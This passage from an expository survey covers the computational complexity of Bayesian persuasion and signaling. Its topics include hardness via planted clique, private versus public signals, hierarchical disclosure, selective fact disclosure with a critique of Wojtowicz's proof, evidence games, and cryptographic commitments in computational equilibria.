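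A single clique of 500 contains only 0.05% of the computers, so finding it would hardly change the sender's average payoff. Dughmi therefore plants about 6,000 cliques, enough to cover some 95% of the network. He argues that this does not make them easier to find, because anyone with a network that hides one clique can plant the other 5,999 himself. The original clique is then indistinguishable from the rest, so an algorithm that recovers a tenth of the cliques recovers the original with probability one tenth. It does become easy to detect that the network contains planted cliques, because they add some 370 million links, about a thousand times the usual chance variation in the total. But the total does not show where the cliques are.

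The last step of the proof recovers cliques from a scheme. Dughmi showed that announcing which clique the vulnerable computer belongs to gives the attacker at least 0.8, so a good scheme exists. He also gave an efficient procedure that recovers a fixed share of the cliques from any scheme worth noticeably more than 0.5. A sender who could always compute his best scheme could therefore solve the planted clique problem.

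### How close the sender can get

The penalty in this proof grows with the size of the cliques, so once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the proof rules out efficient approximation only for very small errors. It excludes an FPTAS, but a PTAS might still have existed. Dughmi ruled out efficient approximation to within a fixed error only for games in which the defender has too many strategies to list.

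*Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2015) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for games with any fixed number of players, without relying on an unproven assumption. Suppose one of the sender's signals leaves the players with a belief spread over 10,000 states. The sender can draw a modest number of states from that belief and tell the players that the truth is equally likely to be any of the states drawn. The number of draws needed to keep every expected payoff close to its original value grows only with the logarithm of the size of the payoff table. The samples average back to the original belief, so the sender can replace each signal with a collection of such samples and lose little. The sender then needs to consider only beliefs of this form, and a linear program finds the best mixture of them.

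The method guarantees that the sender gets within a small error of his optimum and that each player's strategy is within a small error of her best reply. However, it is too slow to use in practice. To keep all 100 entries of a payoff table within 0.1 of their true averages 95% of the time, the bound in the proof requires samples of about 1,700 states, and the algorithm goes through every possible sample.

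Two papers then showed that a much faster algorithm is unlikely. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) ruled out an FPTAS, assuming only P ≠ NP. An algorithm that solves the sender's problem for every prior can also be used to find the single belief that is best for the favoured player, and finding this belief to high precision is NP-hard.

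They also ruled out a PTAS, this time under the planted clique assumption. Instead of a growing penalty, they give the defender a very large number of extra strategies with random payoffs. Each gives her a payoff of −2 against most computers and 18 against a few. If the belief and the attacker's choices are spread over many computers, these strategies give her about −1.25 on average, so she ignores them. If either is concentrated on a few computers, one of the strategies wins against all of those at once. This again forces the sender to look for large, dense groups. However, the gap the proof creates is only about 0.001 when payoffs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm for a sender who would accept an error of 0.01.

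Bhaskar and colleagues found a PTAS for security games in which small changes to the probabilities of the states change the value of any defence only slightly. Dughmi's network game belongs to this class if the penalty stays fixed as the network grows.

Rubinstein's *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The problem 3SAT asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, this takes time exponential in *n* in the worst case. Rubinstein turns such a problem into a game in which each player reports values for about √*n* of the variables. With 10,000 variables, each player reports 100. Two random groups of 100 have a good chance of sharing a condition, much as 23 people have a good chance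 of sharing a birthday, so the players can check each other's answers. The game has roughly *N* = 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, while the original problem takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is *N*¹⁰⁰, or *N* to the power log *N*. So for some fixed error, the sender needs quasi-polynomial time, which is what the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues takes.

Neither assumption is known to imply the other, so they give two separate reasons to doubt that a PTAS exists. Rubinstein considers his assumption more believable because it concerns worst-case hardness.

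His paper also covers a sender who announces one scheme and secretly uses another, such as a mechanic who promises to report every fault in a used car and then calls every car excellent. The players believe the announced scheme and never find out. This sender can do at least as well as an honest one, since he can choose to be honest. The mechanic's lie is easy to find because buyers and cars are simple, but in general, if P ≠ NP, the sender cannot efficiently find a pair of schemes that is even remotely close to the best. An honest sender can get close in quasi-polynomial time.

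### Telling drivers about the roads

Hardness matters less if a simple scheme already does well. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, drivers choose their own routes and the sender, who knows the state of the roads, wants to minimise the average travel time. Selfish drivers can waste time even when they know everything. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road because it is never slower, so everyone needs an hour. Splitting the traffic evenly would bring the average down to 45 minutes. When travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, selfish routing takes at most 4/3 as long as the best routing, and the two-road example reaches that limit.

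It follows that telling drivers everything is never more than a third worse than the best scheme. Full information can only help a planner who assigns the routes, so his best routing with it is at least as fast as whatever drivers do under any other scheme. Selfish drivers with full information take at most 4/3 as long as they would under the planner's routing.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. The proof uses two facts: closing a road can speed up traffic, and choosing which roads to close is computationally hard. A sender can in effect close an open road by making drivers think it is probably blocked. Thus, at least when travel times are linear, a traffic service that broadcasts everything it knows offers as good a guarantee as any efficient method could.

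### Voters who decide separately

Suppose now that receivers do not affect one another, and each chooses only between yes and no. For example, two committee members each decide whether to back proposals, and a proposal goes forward if at least one member backs it. A third of the proposals are good. A member gains 1 from backing a good proposal, loses 1 from backing a bad one and gets 0 otherwise. A lobbyist who knows which proposals are good wants every proposal to go forward.

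If he has to publish a single report on each proposal, the members always hold the same belief and act alike, so he faces the prosecutor's problem again. Of 300 proposals, he praises the 100 good ones and 100 of the bad ones, and those 200 go forward. If he can write to each member separately, he praises the good proposals to both, 100 of the bad ones only to the first member, and the other 100 only to the second. Each member receives 200 favourable reports, of which 100 are about good proposals, so she is willing to back all 200. Every proposal then has at least one member's backing, so all 300 go forward.

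The members gain nothing on average in either case. The lobbyist does better with private letters because he can lead the members to make mistakes on different proposals. If he tossed a separate coin for each member and each bad proposal, both would wrongly back about 50 of them, and about 250 proposals would go forward. If he were paid per vote instead, the public report would serve him just as well, since each member backs 200 proposals under every scheme.

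The example comes from Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), which gives it for any number of receivers. With 99 members and one good proposal in a hundred, every proposal still passes when the letters are private, but only 2% pass when the report is public.

Private signals are also easier to compute. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, studied the case of two states, such as a good and a bad product. In the good state, the sender recommends the product to everyone. In the bad state, he can recommend it to each person only up to a certain frequency, which depends only on her own payoffs. He then only has to choose which people get false recommendations together, and this choice doesn't affect whether they obey, because nobody sees anyone else's recommendation. If he cares only about the number of buyers,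 he can find the best choice in polynomial time. If extra buyers bring him diminishing returns, he can efficiently get about 63% of the optimum, and doing better is NP-hard. Dughmi and Xu showed that in this second case he can reach 63% by tossing a separate coin for each person, without knowing exactly what each set of buyers is worth to him. They also showed how to compute the best private scheme with many states when the sender counts buyers or has increasing returns.

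Finding a near-optimal public signal is hard even for a sender who only wants as many yes votes as possible. In Dughmi and Xu's proof, each voter has one state in which she gains ½ by voting yes. Some pairs of voters are rivals, and a voter loses 1 by voting yes in a rival's state. In any other state she loses 1/(4*n*), where *n* is the number of voters. Two rivals never both vote yes after the same public signal, because each would have to think her own state at least twice as likely as the other's. The sender therefore has to sort the voters into large groups without rivals, which is a graph-colouring problem. It is NP-hard to tell whether three such groups can cover almost everyone or whether every such group contains less than a ninth of the voters. The sender's best expected share of yes votes is about 1/3 in the first case and below 1/9 in the second, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee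 a share within 1/9 of the best. Other versions of the colouring problem rule out approximation within any constant factor. Both limits assume only that P ≠ NP.

The same instance is easy with private signals. The sender can tell each voter to vote yes unless the state belongs to one of that voter's rivals. The voter obeys because the possible gain of ½ outweighs the small losses, which total less than ¼.

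The proof that the sender's problem is hard depends on voters voting no over a loss of 1/(4*n*), or 0.00025 with 1,000 voters. If they overlooked losses that small, the sender could announce the state, and everyone except the rivals of the voter that state belongs to would vote yes. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found a PTAS of this kind for a model of elections by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara, in which a moderator decides what voters learn about a ballot measure. The PTAS approximately maximises the number of yes votes if voters still vote yes when they are almost indifferent.

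### When some receivers overhear others

Many organisations fall between the public and private cases, because supervisors read what their staff receive. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) considers a supplier who sells to companies with several layers of managers. Each manager sees every report her subordinates receive. If nobody has more than one immediate superior, the reporting lines form a set of trees, called a forest. The product is either good or bad, and each manager decides whether to buy it.

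In one example, a supplier has 600 products, 300 of them good, and needs at least two of three managers to buy each one. The boss buys if a product is at least 50% likely to be good, and her two department heads, Ann and Bob, need two-thirds. Suppose each manager sees only their own reports. The supplier tells the boss nothing, and she always buys because half of the products are good. He praises every good product to both heads and each bad one to only one of them, splitting the bad ones evenly. Each head then sees 450 favourable reports, 300 of them true, and buys whenever the report is favourable. Every product therefore gets at least two buyers, and the supplier makes the sale all 600 times.

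If the boss reads both heads' reports, this scheme fails, since she knows that a product is bad whenever the reports differ. The supplier could send everyone the same report, praising the good products and half of the bad ones, which makes 450 sales. He does better by sometimes withholding praise from good products:

| | Praised to both | Only to Ann | Only to Bob | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
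| 300 good products | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 300 bad products | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the reports differ, the boss is now at even odds, so she buys along with the head who received the favourable one. Each head's favourable reports are true 200 times in 300, which is just enough to persuade that head to buy. The supplier makes 500 sales, which Zabarnyi shows is the maximum. If Ann could also read Bob's reports, he could make at most 450.

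With two states, an optimal fully public signal is easy to compute, because the receivers' shared belief is a single number and the sender only has to check the points at which a receiver changes her mind. In a hierarchy, the difficulty depends on who sees whose signals and on what the sender wants. For forests, Zabarnyi gives polynomial-time algorithms for a sender who cares only about how many managers buy, or who earns a fixed amount from each. For the first objective, the scheme can use exponentially many signals, so the algorithm produces a compact description of it. If each buyer is worth more when others buy too, there is no FPTAS unless P = NP, even when every company is a chain of three managers. The same objective is easy to optimize with fully private signals. For hierarchies with few layers, the sender can still secure a constant fraction of the optimum.

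When some managers answer to two superiors who do not see all of each other's reports, the sender's problem has no FPTAS, again unless P = NP, even if the sender cares only about the number of buyers. This holds with just two layers of managers.

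## Choosing which facts to disclose

The senders so far could create any signals, with any probabilities, as long as they announced the scheme in advance. Often, though, the evidence already exists, and the sender can leave facts out but cannot invent them. For example, a defence lawyer decides which witnesses to call, and a job applicant decides which referees to name.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how hard it is to choose which facts to disclose. He cites an estimate that persuasion, including law, advertising and politics, makes up a quarter of GDP, and he wants to explain why it takes so much skilled labour. He argues that a persuasive selection of facts is hard to find but easy to check once found. He compares it to a mathematical proof, which is much easier to read than to discover.

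His problem starts from a list of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. The sender wants the receiver to believe a claim that is true in some of these worlds, which make up his goal. He also has a list of facts, each of which rules out some worlds. The receiver strikes out every world that conflicts with a reported fact, and her belief in the goal becomes:

(probability of the remaining worlds in the goal) / (probability of all remaining worlds).

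The question is whether any selection of facts raises this belief to a given threshold *p*.

### Facts that only work together

Suppose a theft has six equally likely suspects: three members of staff (e1, e2 and e3) and three visitors (n1, n2 and n3). An insurer does not have to pay if a member of staff did it, so its lawyer wants to convince an arbitrator that one did. The lawyer knows three facts. The thief was tall, which rules out n1 and e3. The thief had dark hair, which rules out n2 and e3. Finally, e2 was abroad at the time.

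| Facts reported | Suspects left | Belief that staff did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | e1, e2, e3, n1, n2, n3 | 1/2 |
| 1 (tall) | e1, e2, n2, n3 | 1/2 |
| 2 (dark hair) | e1, e2, n1, n3 | 1/2 |
| 3 (e2 abroad) | e1, e3, n1, n2, n3 | 2/5 |
| 1 and 2 | e1, e2, n3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | e1, n2, n3 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | e1, n1, n3 | 1/3 |
| All three | e1, n3 | 1/2 |

The thief's height clears one visitor and one employee, so disclosing it alone changes nothing. The same is true of the hair colour. But both facts clear the same employee, so together they clear two visitors and only one employee. A lawyer who tested the facts one at a time and kept only those that helped would keep none. With three facts he can try all eight selections, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

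When the facts do not interact, choosing which ones to disclose is easy. Wojtowicz's example is a set of independent measurements, from which anyone can pick the favorable ones. Suppose a drug either works, so that each patient recovers with probability 3/4, or does nothing, so that each recovers with probability 1/2. A doctor thinks the two equally likely. Ten patients took the drug and six recovered. Each recovery she hears about multiplies her odds that the drug works by 1.5, and each failure halves them, regardless of what else she has heard. All ten results together would lower her belief that the drug works from 50% to 42%. The drug company can decide on each result separately, and by reporting only the six recoveries it raises her belief to 92%.

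### A wrong proof of a true theorem

Wojtowicz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because anyone can check a given selection by striking out the excluded worlds, adding up the rest and comparing the result with *p*. The receiver therefore needs little computing power, unlike someone who has to read an encrypted signal. But this check is quick only if the worlds are few enough to list. The auditor with 60 invoices faced a #P-hard count before anyone had told her anything, and checking an argument could be as hard for her as finding one.

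For the second half, Wojtowicz starts from the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given a set and a list of its subsets, whether we can choose some of them so that every element is in exactly one chosen subset. He turns each subset into a fact and sets the threshold at 1, so that the receiver must become certain. This proof contains two errors.

The first error is setting the threshold at 1, which requires the receiver to be certain. To achieve this, the sender must rule out every world outside the goal. Reporting another fact never brings a world back, so if any selection of facts achieves certainty, reporting all of them does too. (True facts never rule out the actual world, so at least one world always remains.) The sender can therefore report all his facts and check whether that is enough. This makes the problem easy at a threshold of 1, so a proof that uses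 only this threshold cannot show that the problem is hard.

The second error is in the translation between the two problems. An exact cover needs subsets that do not overlap, but Wojtowicz's construction only ensures that no element is in all of them. For example, no element of {1,2,3} is in all three of the subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, so the corresponding facts together make the receiver certain. But every two of these subsets overlap, and there is no exact cover. The translation also fails in the other direction. If the only subset on the list is {1,2,3}, it is an exact cover, but the corresponding fact raises the receiver's belief only to 1/4.

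The theorem still holds because the problem is NP-hard when the threshold can be below 1. One way to see why is through the set cover problem, which asks, for example, whether some group of four applicants together has all the skills a project needs. Set cover is NP-hard if the lists of applicants and skills can be long.

To turn set cover into a persuasion problem, suppose the lawyer has ten facts about another theft. Each fact clears some of the visitors and one of ten members of staff, a different one for each fact. No fact clears the last visitor, who is as likely to be the thief as each member of staff. Every other visitor is ten times as likely. If even one of those other visitors remains under suspicion, the odds that a member of staff did it are at most 10 to 11. If four facts clear all the other visitors, six members of staff and the last visitor remain, and the arbitrator is 6/7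 sure that a member of staff did it. If it takes five facts, the arbitrator is only 5/6 sure. The lawyer can therefore reach a threshold of 6/7 only if four or fewer of his facts together clear all the other visitors. A fast method for choosing his facts would also solve set cover.

Wojtowicz posted a revised version of his paper in September 2025, and its abstract still mentions a "novel proof" of the result. The result is true, so the abstract would not have to change even if the proof did. In May 2026, the proceedings page for the published paper had no correction notice.

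### Why people are persuadable

Wojtowicz also uses the theorem to argue that people accept others' arguments, even when all the relevant information is public, because they could not easily have found those arguments themselves. This is surely true of some arguments, since many people can follow a proof they would never have found, but his model does not imply it. A receiver who already has all the facts only needs to strike out the worlds they exclude, which is the same quick computation as checking the sender's selection. An arbitrator who knows all three facts about the first theft puts the chance that staff did it at 1/2. If the lawyer reminds her of two of them, she has no reason to move to 2/3 unless she forgets the third.

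Searching for facts to report is hard in this model only when the sender is trying to make his case look stronger than the full evidence does. If all the facts together reach the threshold, he can report them all without searching. In the second theft, the ten facts clear every member of staff and prove that the last visitor did it, but the lawyer's four facts make the arbitrator 86% sure of the opposite. The theorem therefore helps explain why building a misleading case takes work, but not why people believe it.

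Wojtowicz's explanation works better if the sender may report only a limited number of facts. He mentions applications that allow no more than three letters of recommendation. With a limit, even an honest sender can face a hard search. Suppose he wants to prove a true claim with 20 facts out of 60. He needs 20 that rule out every alternative between them, which is set cover again, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations. A busy receiver gains a lot from someone who has found them, and no further true fact can overturn her conclusion. (If the limit is three facts out of 60, there are only 34,220 combinations, and a computer can try them all.)

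Wojtowicz suggests that when the information is public, the persuader offers a model, a story about which facts matter, instead of disclosing facts. He says that choosing a model is equivalent to choosing facts, but he does not prove it. His formal definition uses the probability of a model given the claim, whereas the original problem uses the probability of the claim given the facts. A receiver who accepts such a story also has to disregard facts she knows, and the difficulty of inventing stories does not explain why she would.

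Part of the sender's advantage in this model comes from the receiver ignoring what the sender left out, which has nothing to do with computation. The drug company needs only a trivial search to move the doctor from 42% to 92%. Even if the drug does nothing, five patients in ten recover on average, and a report of five recoveries would take her to 88%, so her belief rises whether or not the drug works. This cannot happen to a Bayesian who knows how the company selects its results, because her posteriors must average to her prior. If she knew that ten patients took the drug and that the company reports every recovery, she would count the four missing patients as failures and arrive at 42%.

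If the sender's problem is hard to compute, that protects a naive receiver, because the sender may fail to find the selection of facts that would mislead her most. Wojtowicz worries that AI will make persuasion easy. If P ≠ NP, no machine can solve every instance of the problem quickly, but a machine could still search much faster than a lawyer, and easy cases like the drug trial need no search. Experiments are needed to measure how persuasive AI systems are.

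### When the sender commits to a rule

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) studies a receiver who does consider what the sender left out. She wants to accept in some states and reject in the others, while the sender always wants her to accept. He can send only certain signals in each state. For example, a job candidate cannot show a degree she does not have. The receiver is a perfect Bayesian who knows which signals are possible in each state.

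Suppose a recruitment agency has 300 candidates, 100 good and 200 bad, and each candidate must show an employer one certificate from five tests. The good candidates have passed all five tests. Each bad candidate has passed only one, and the numbers of bad candidates who passed each test are 70, 50, 40, 30 and 10. The employer hires everyone who shows a particular certificate if at least half of them are good.

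If the agency commits to a rule for which certificate each candidate shows, it only has to decide how to spread the good candidates over the tests, because the bad ones have no choice of certificate. It needs a group of tests with exactly 100 bad candidates between them, and the first and fourth tests fit. It tells 70 good candidates to show the first certificate and 30 to show the fourth, and the employer hires all 200 people who show either. No rule can do better, because the employer never hires more bad candidates than good ones. With five tests the agency can find such a group by trial and error, but splitting a long list of large numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, and Hoefer and colleagues use this to prove that problems of this kind are hard.

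The example has only one type of good candidate. If there are many types, each with different certificates, the agency can do much worse. The hard part is deciding which signals should convince the employer. Once that is settled, a linear program can do the rest. Hoefer and colleagues give a simple algorithm that tries each signal as the only convincing one and keeps the best result. In the example, it would have every good candidate show the first certificate, which gives 170 hires instead of 200. In general, it guarantees at least 1/(2*n*) of the best possible payoff, where *n* is the number of states.

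At least half of the people hired under the best rule are good. They come from at most *n* states, so at least one state supplies 1/*n* of them, or 1/(2*n*) of all hires. Everyone in that state can show the same convincing certificate, and the algorithm tries it, so it achieves at least 1/(2*n*) of the optimum. With 100 states, that is only half a percent. But no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more in the worst case unless P = NP, because it is NP-hard to guarantee 1/*n*¹⁻ᵋ of the optimum for any fixed ε > 0.

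The difficulty disappears if the sender can always say nothing. If candidates may apply without showing a certificate, the agency can send all 100 good candidates and 100 bad ones without certificates, and have the remaining 100 bad ones show theirs. The employer knows the rule and hires everyone who shows nothing. In general, if silence is a convincing signal, the sender can use it in place of every other convincing signal, just as the prosecutor could merge a fingerprint match and an eyewitness report into one recommendation. If silence is unconvincing, it can likewise replace every other unconvincing signal. The sender can therefore find his best rule in polynomial time by solving two linear programs, one in which silence is the only convincing signal and one in which it is the only unconvincing one.

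Wojtowicz's sender can also say nothing, but this does not make his problem easier. The agency can make silence mean "hire" because the employer knows its rule. A receiver who takes reports at face value infers nothing from silence, so her belief depends on exactly which facts she hears.

### When the receiver commits to a rule

The employer could instead announce in advance which certificates it will accept, and candidates would show an accepted one if they had it. In the example, it should accept only the fifth. It would hire all 100 good candidates and 10 bad ones, judging 290 of the 300 candidates correctly. Under the agency's rule, it judges only 200 correctly, no better than if it rejected everyone.

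The employer now has to do the hard computation, and the agency's part is trivial. The employer wants a list of certificates such that most good candidates have at least one and few bad candidates have any. With one type of good candidate, the employer can test each certificate separately. With many types, it may have to accept several certificates, and whether to add one depends on which bad candidates already qualify through the others.

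The employer's worst case is much milder than the agency's. Without looking at any evidence, the employer can accept everyone or reject everyone, whichever is better, and be right at least half the time. This guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed share above one half is NP-hard. An employer with limited computing power therefore cannot be sure of gaining much from the evidence, however informative it is.

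Letting candidates show nothing does not help either. The employer can accept those who show nothing, in which case everyone will show nothing, or reject them, which leaves it with the original problem. Limiting the number of certificates each candidate has does help. With at most two each, an efficient algorithm gets at least 91% of the best payoff, but with three, the guarantee falls to 53%.

The employer does not need to commit to its rule. Hoefer and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein that the receiver's best rule is also part of an equilibrium of the game without commitment. If the good candidates all show the fifth certificate, it is in the employer's interest to accept that certificate and reject the others. The agency's scheme with silence does need commitment. Without it, the agency would tell every candidate to show nothing, and the employer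 would hire none of them because only a third are good.

The receiver's problem is trivial if the sender can prove exactly which state he is in. She then rejects everything except a complete proof that she should accept, and she is always right, however skilled the sender is at selecting evidence. If the doctor knew there were ten patients, she could do much the same by ignoring any report that did not cover all of them.

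## Signals that a polynomial-time receiver cannot read

A receiver who accepts only complete proof is safe from selective evidence, provided that she can read the proof. Cryptography lets a sender publish a message that fully determines the answer to a question, yet a receiver with limited computing power learns nothing from it. A receiver with unlimited computing power would work out the answer, so the sender may benefit from the difference between the two.

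The standard tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope and is unrelated to the sender's commitment to a signaling scheme. To seal a yes-or-no fact, the sender feeds it into a public procedure together with a long random string and publishes the resulting code. He can open the envelope later by releasing a key, and anyone can quickly check that the key fits. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) requires two properties. First, the codes must hide the fact, so codes for "yes" and "no" must be computationally indistinguishable. This means that no polynomial-time procedure can tell them apart with more than negligible success, where a negligible quantity shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. Second, the codes must bind the sender, so that no code opens both ways. The code therefore determines the answer, and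 a reader with enough time can find it by trying every key. Cryptographers generally assume that such schemes exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### A filing that fixes the truth

This variant of the courtroom example does not come from the literature. Suppose that, to stop prosecutors from hiding evidence, a law requires them to publish a filing for every defendant that logically determines whether he is guilty. The prosecutor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the correct word, "guilty" or "innocent", and keeps the key that opens it. Next to the commitment he prints the recommendation from his old scheme, which is "convict" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows that he does this.

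A judge with unlimited computing power opens all the codes and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. She would do the same with any other filing that obeyed the law, so the classical optimum under this law is 30%. A polynomial-time judge cannot tell the codes of guilty defendants from those of innocent ones, so she has only the recommendation to go on and convicts 60. The prosecutor gains 30 convictions from the judge's limited computing power, and the judge's correct verdicts fall from 100 to 70.

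The judge can win those verdicts back by announcing, before the prosecutor chooses his scheme, that she will ignore any unreadable filing and any recommendation attached to it. If he encrypts the truth, she acquits everyone. If he files in plain words, he gets his 30 convictions, so he files in plain words. She can enforce the rule by demanding the key along with any code. Checking a key is easy, and it spares her from judging whether the code is breakable.

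The rule works only if she sticks to it. At exactly even odds, she loses no accuracy by ignoring the recommendation, but the prosecutor can change that. If he seals the truth and recommends convicting the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, she will be right 90 times by following him and 70 times by keeping to her rule. If she is likely to give in at that point, the prosecutor can go back to recommending 60 convictions.

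Buyers can also respond to unreadable information by assuming the worst. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) models a seller who packages loans into many pools. The seller knows which classes of loans are lemons, meaning they are certain to default, and the buyers don't. Everyone can see which loans are in which pool. Lemons do little damage if the seller spreads them at random, but the seller can gain by concentrating them in a few pools. Suppose good loans default half the time and a product pays out only if at most 60 of the 100 loans in its pool default. The product fails about 2% of the time if all the loans are good, and about 46% of the time if 20 are lemons.

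A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every possible set of lemon classes for suspicious crowding. Arora and colleagues assume that polynomial-time buyers cannot tell a rigged portfolio from a random one, so these buyers price every portfolio as if the seller had rigged it. The assumption is related to the planted clique assumption, with a dense group in place of a clique. In a numerical illustration, a seller who sells his loans without pooling them loses 6.2% of the portfolio's lemon-free value to hidden information. Pooling reduces the loss to 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power, but raises it to 8.5% if they are polynomial-time, close to the 9% he would lose by selling nothing.

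The prosecutor gains from the judge's computational limits because he has committed to a scheme that the judge knows. The seller has made no such commitment and has no evident way to prove that he assembled his pools honestly, so he loses from his buyers' limits.

### Equilibrium when nobody can break the code

The claim that a polynomial-time judge convicts 60% needs a qualification, because following the recommendation is not exactly optimal for her. She could do slightly better by guessing a key at random, following the truth if the key fits, and otherwise following the recommendation. Two guesses are better than one. The improvement is tiny. If the key has 128 bits, a judge who tests a trillion keys a second for a year has about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding it. But every polynomial-time rule has a slightly better one that runs a little longer, so she has no best rule. The usual definition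 of a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others', therefore cannot be met.

Halpern and colleagues study such signals in a small game. One player seals a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, and the other guesses which it is. The first player then opens or destroys the envelope, and she wins only if she opens it and the guess is wrong. Replacing the envelope with a cryptographic commitment gives a sequence of games, one for each key length. In these games, a player with unlimited computing power could tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1, because they are different strings. With a real envelope, the two situations belong to the same information set, meaning that the second player cannot tell them apart. Halpern and colleagues' definition lets the games with commitments represent the envelope game as long as no polynomial-time player can exploit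 the difference between the strings.

They then call a set of strategies a computational Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. They prove that every equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the coded games. An economist can therefore analyse the envelope game without dealing with the cryptography.

Codes also allow some outcomes that envelopes do not. Suppose two players want their choices to match, and the first chooses at random between two options. If she seals her choice in a real envelope, the second player cannot match it more than half the time. If she seals it in a code with a key that the second player knows, they match every time. How much a bounded reader can learn from a code therefore depends on how the sender made it. If a prosecutor drew his keys from a short list, for example, any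 judge could try them all and learn the truth.

Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, consider this approach too cumbersome for economists and too sensitive to extreme payoffs. If a player had one chance in 2ⁿ of guessing a key and won 2ⁿ by doing so, the guess would be worth 1 on average, and an equilibrium that ignored it would break down. They propose comparing strategies by the payoffs players could observe. In their test, a player tries her current strategy many times and an alternative equally often, then compares the average payoffs. The strategies are a pseudo-equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative, the alternative is not noticeably more likely to come out ahead than behind. The number of trials may grow only polynomially with the key length, so a player almost certainly never sees a lucky guess, and the size of its payoff doesn't affect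 the comparison.

In ordinary games of fixed size with bounded payoffs, this definition gives exactly the Nash equilibria. Psomas and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium with ideal envelopes becomes a pseudo-equilibrium when real codes replace them. The theorem requires the code's security to rest on a fact about the world, such as the hardness of a problem. It does not cover protocols that are secure only if most participants are honest, because their honesty depends on their incentives. One can doubt that a rational player should ignore a rare event however much is at stake, but this does not affect the courtroom, where the judge's payoff never exceeds 1 and both definitions allow her to follow the recommendation.

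### Why unreadable signals do not beat the classical optimum

The sealed filing got the prosecutor back to 60%, which he could have achieved with an unlimited judge if there had been no law. A short argument, which also does not come from the literature, shows that a cleverer code could not get him to 70%.

Suppose the sender can use any signals, however obscure, and the receiver has a polynomial-time rule for turning signals into actions that no other polynomial-time rule beats by more than a tiny amount ε. The frequencies with which she takes each action in each state define an ordinary scheme of recommendations. This scheme satisfies every obedience constraint to within ε. If it did not, there would be actions *a* and *b* such that she would gain more than ε on average by taking *b* whenever her rule tells her to take *a*. Making this substitution adds only one step to her rule, so the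 new rule would also run in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption.

The frequencies therefore satisfy every obedience constraint to within ε, so the sender can do no better than the optimum of his linear program with the constraints loosened by ε. For a fixed program, that optimum exceeds the classical one by at most a constant times ε. In the courtroom, the loosened constraint is 0.3*g* − 0.7*i* ≥ −ε, and the highest possible conviction rate is 0.6 + ε. The sender can always reach the classical optimum by sending plain recommendations. So in a fixed problem with no duty to disclose, the receiver's limits neither help nor hurt the sender.

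A duty to disclose does not change the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve, but it lowers the rate he can achieve against a judge with unlimited computation. The law lowers that rate by 30 percentage points, and the judge's computational limits let him recover all 30. He can never gain more from those limits than such a law takes away.

The constant matters if the problem can change as the keys get longer. The commuter prefers driving in the rain by a margin of δ. If it always rains, the classical optimum for a city that wants her to walk is zero, but if she tolerates a loss of ε, she might walk on a share ε/δ of days. With δ fixed at 0.001 and ε negligible, that share is practically zero. If δ shrank as fast as ε, she might walk every day. The argument also does not cover receivers with so many actions that finding a good one is itself hard.

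It assumes, too, that the receiver notices when she could do better. The doctor who took the drug company's reports at face value did not. (A receiver who learns by trial and error satisfies the condition in the long run if her swap regret is low.)

Finally, the receiver has to know which action she is taking. In *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, Hubáček and Park study games in which players do not know this, because they choose among encrypted versions of their actions. Suppose a client can leave her money in the bank or buy one of two funds. Fund B always loses her 1. Fund A is equally likely to gain or lose her 1, and only her adviser knows which it will be. He earns a commission only on fund B. If she can read his advice, she never buys B.

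Now suppose the adviser gives his client an encrypted order, which her bank can carry out but she cannot read. He orders A when it will gain and B when A would lose. She breaks even on average, just as she would by leaving the money in the bank or always buying A, so she is willing to sign. The adviser sells B half the time, compared with never under the classical optimum. An unlimited client would decrypt the orders and refuse to buy B, but a bounded client can only accept the whole package or choose without advice. In a game, the corresponding solution is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hubáček and Park show that players who talk beforehand and use encryption can reach the payoffs of any such equilibrium without a trusted mediator. A receiver who makes her own decision, as the judge does, can always swap one action for another, so the ceiling holds for her.

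### Hiding the draw from the sender

Limits on the sender's computing power can also help him keep his word. *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar 2026), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, takes bank stress tests as its main application. The sender is a regulator, the receivers are depositors, and the hidden state is a bank's balance sheet. Depositors may start a run on a weak bank if the regulator reveals everything, but weak banks escape market discipline if he reveals nothing. The best disclosure rule may therefore have to be partly random.

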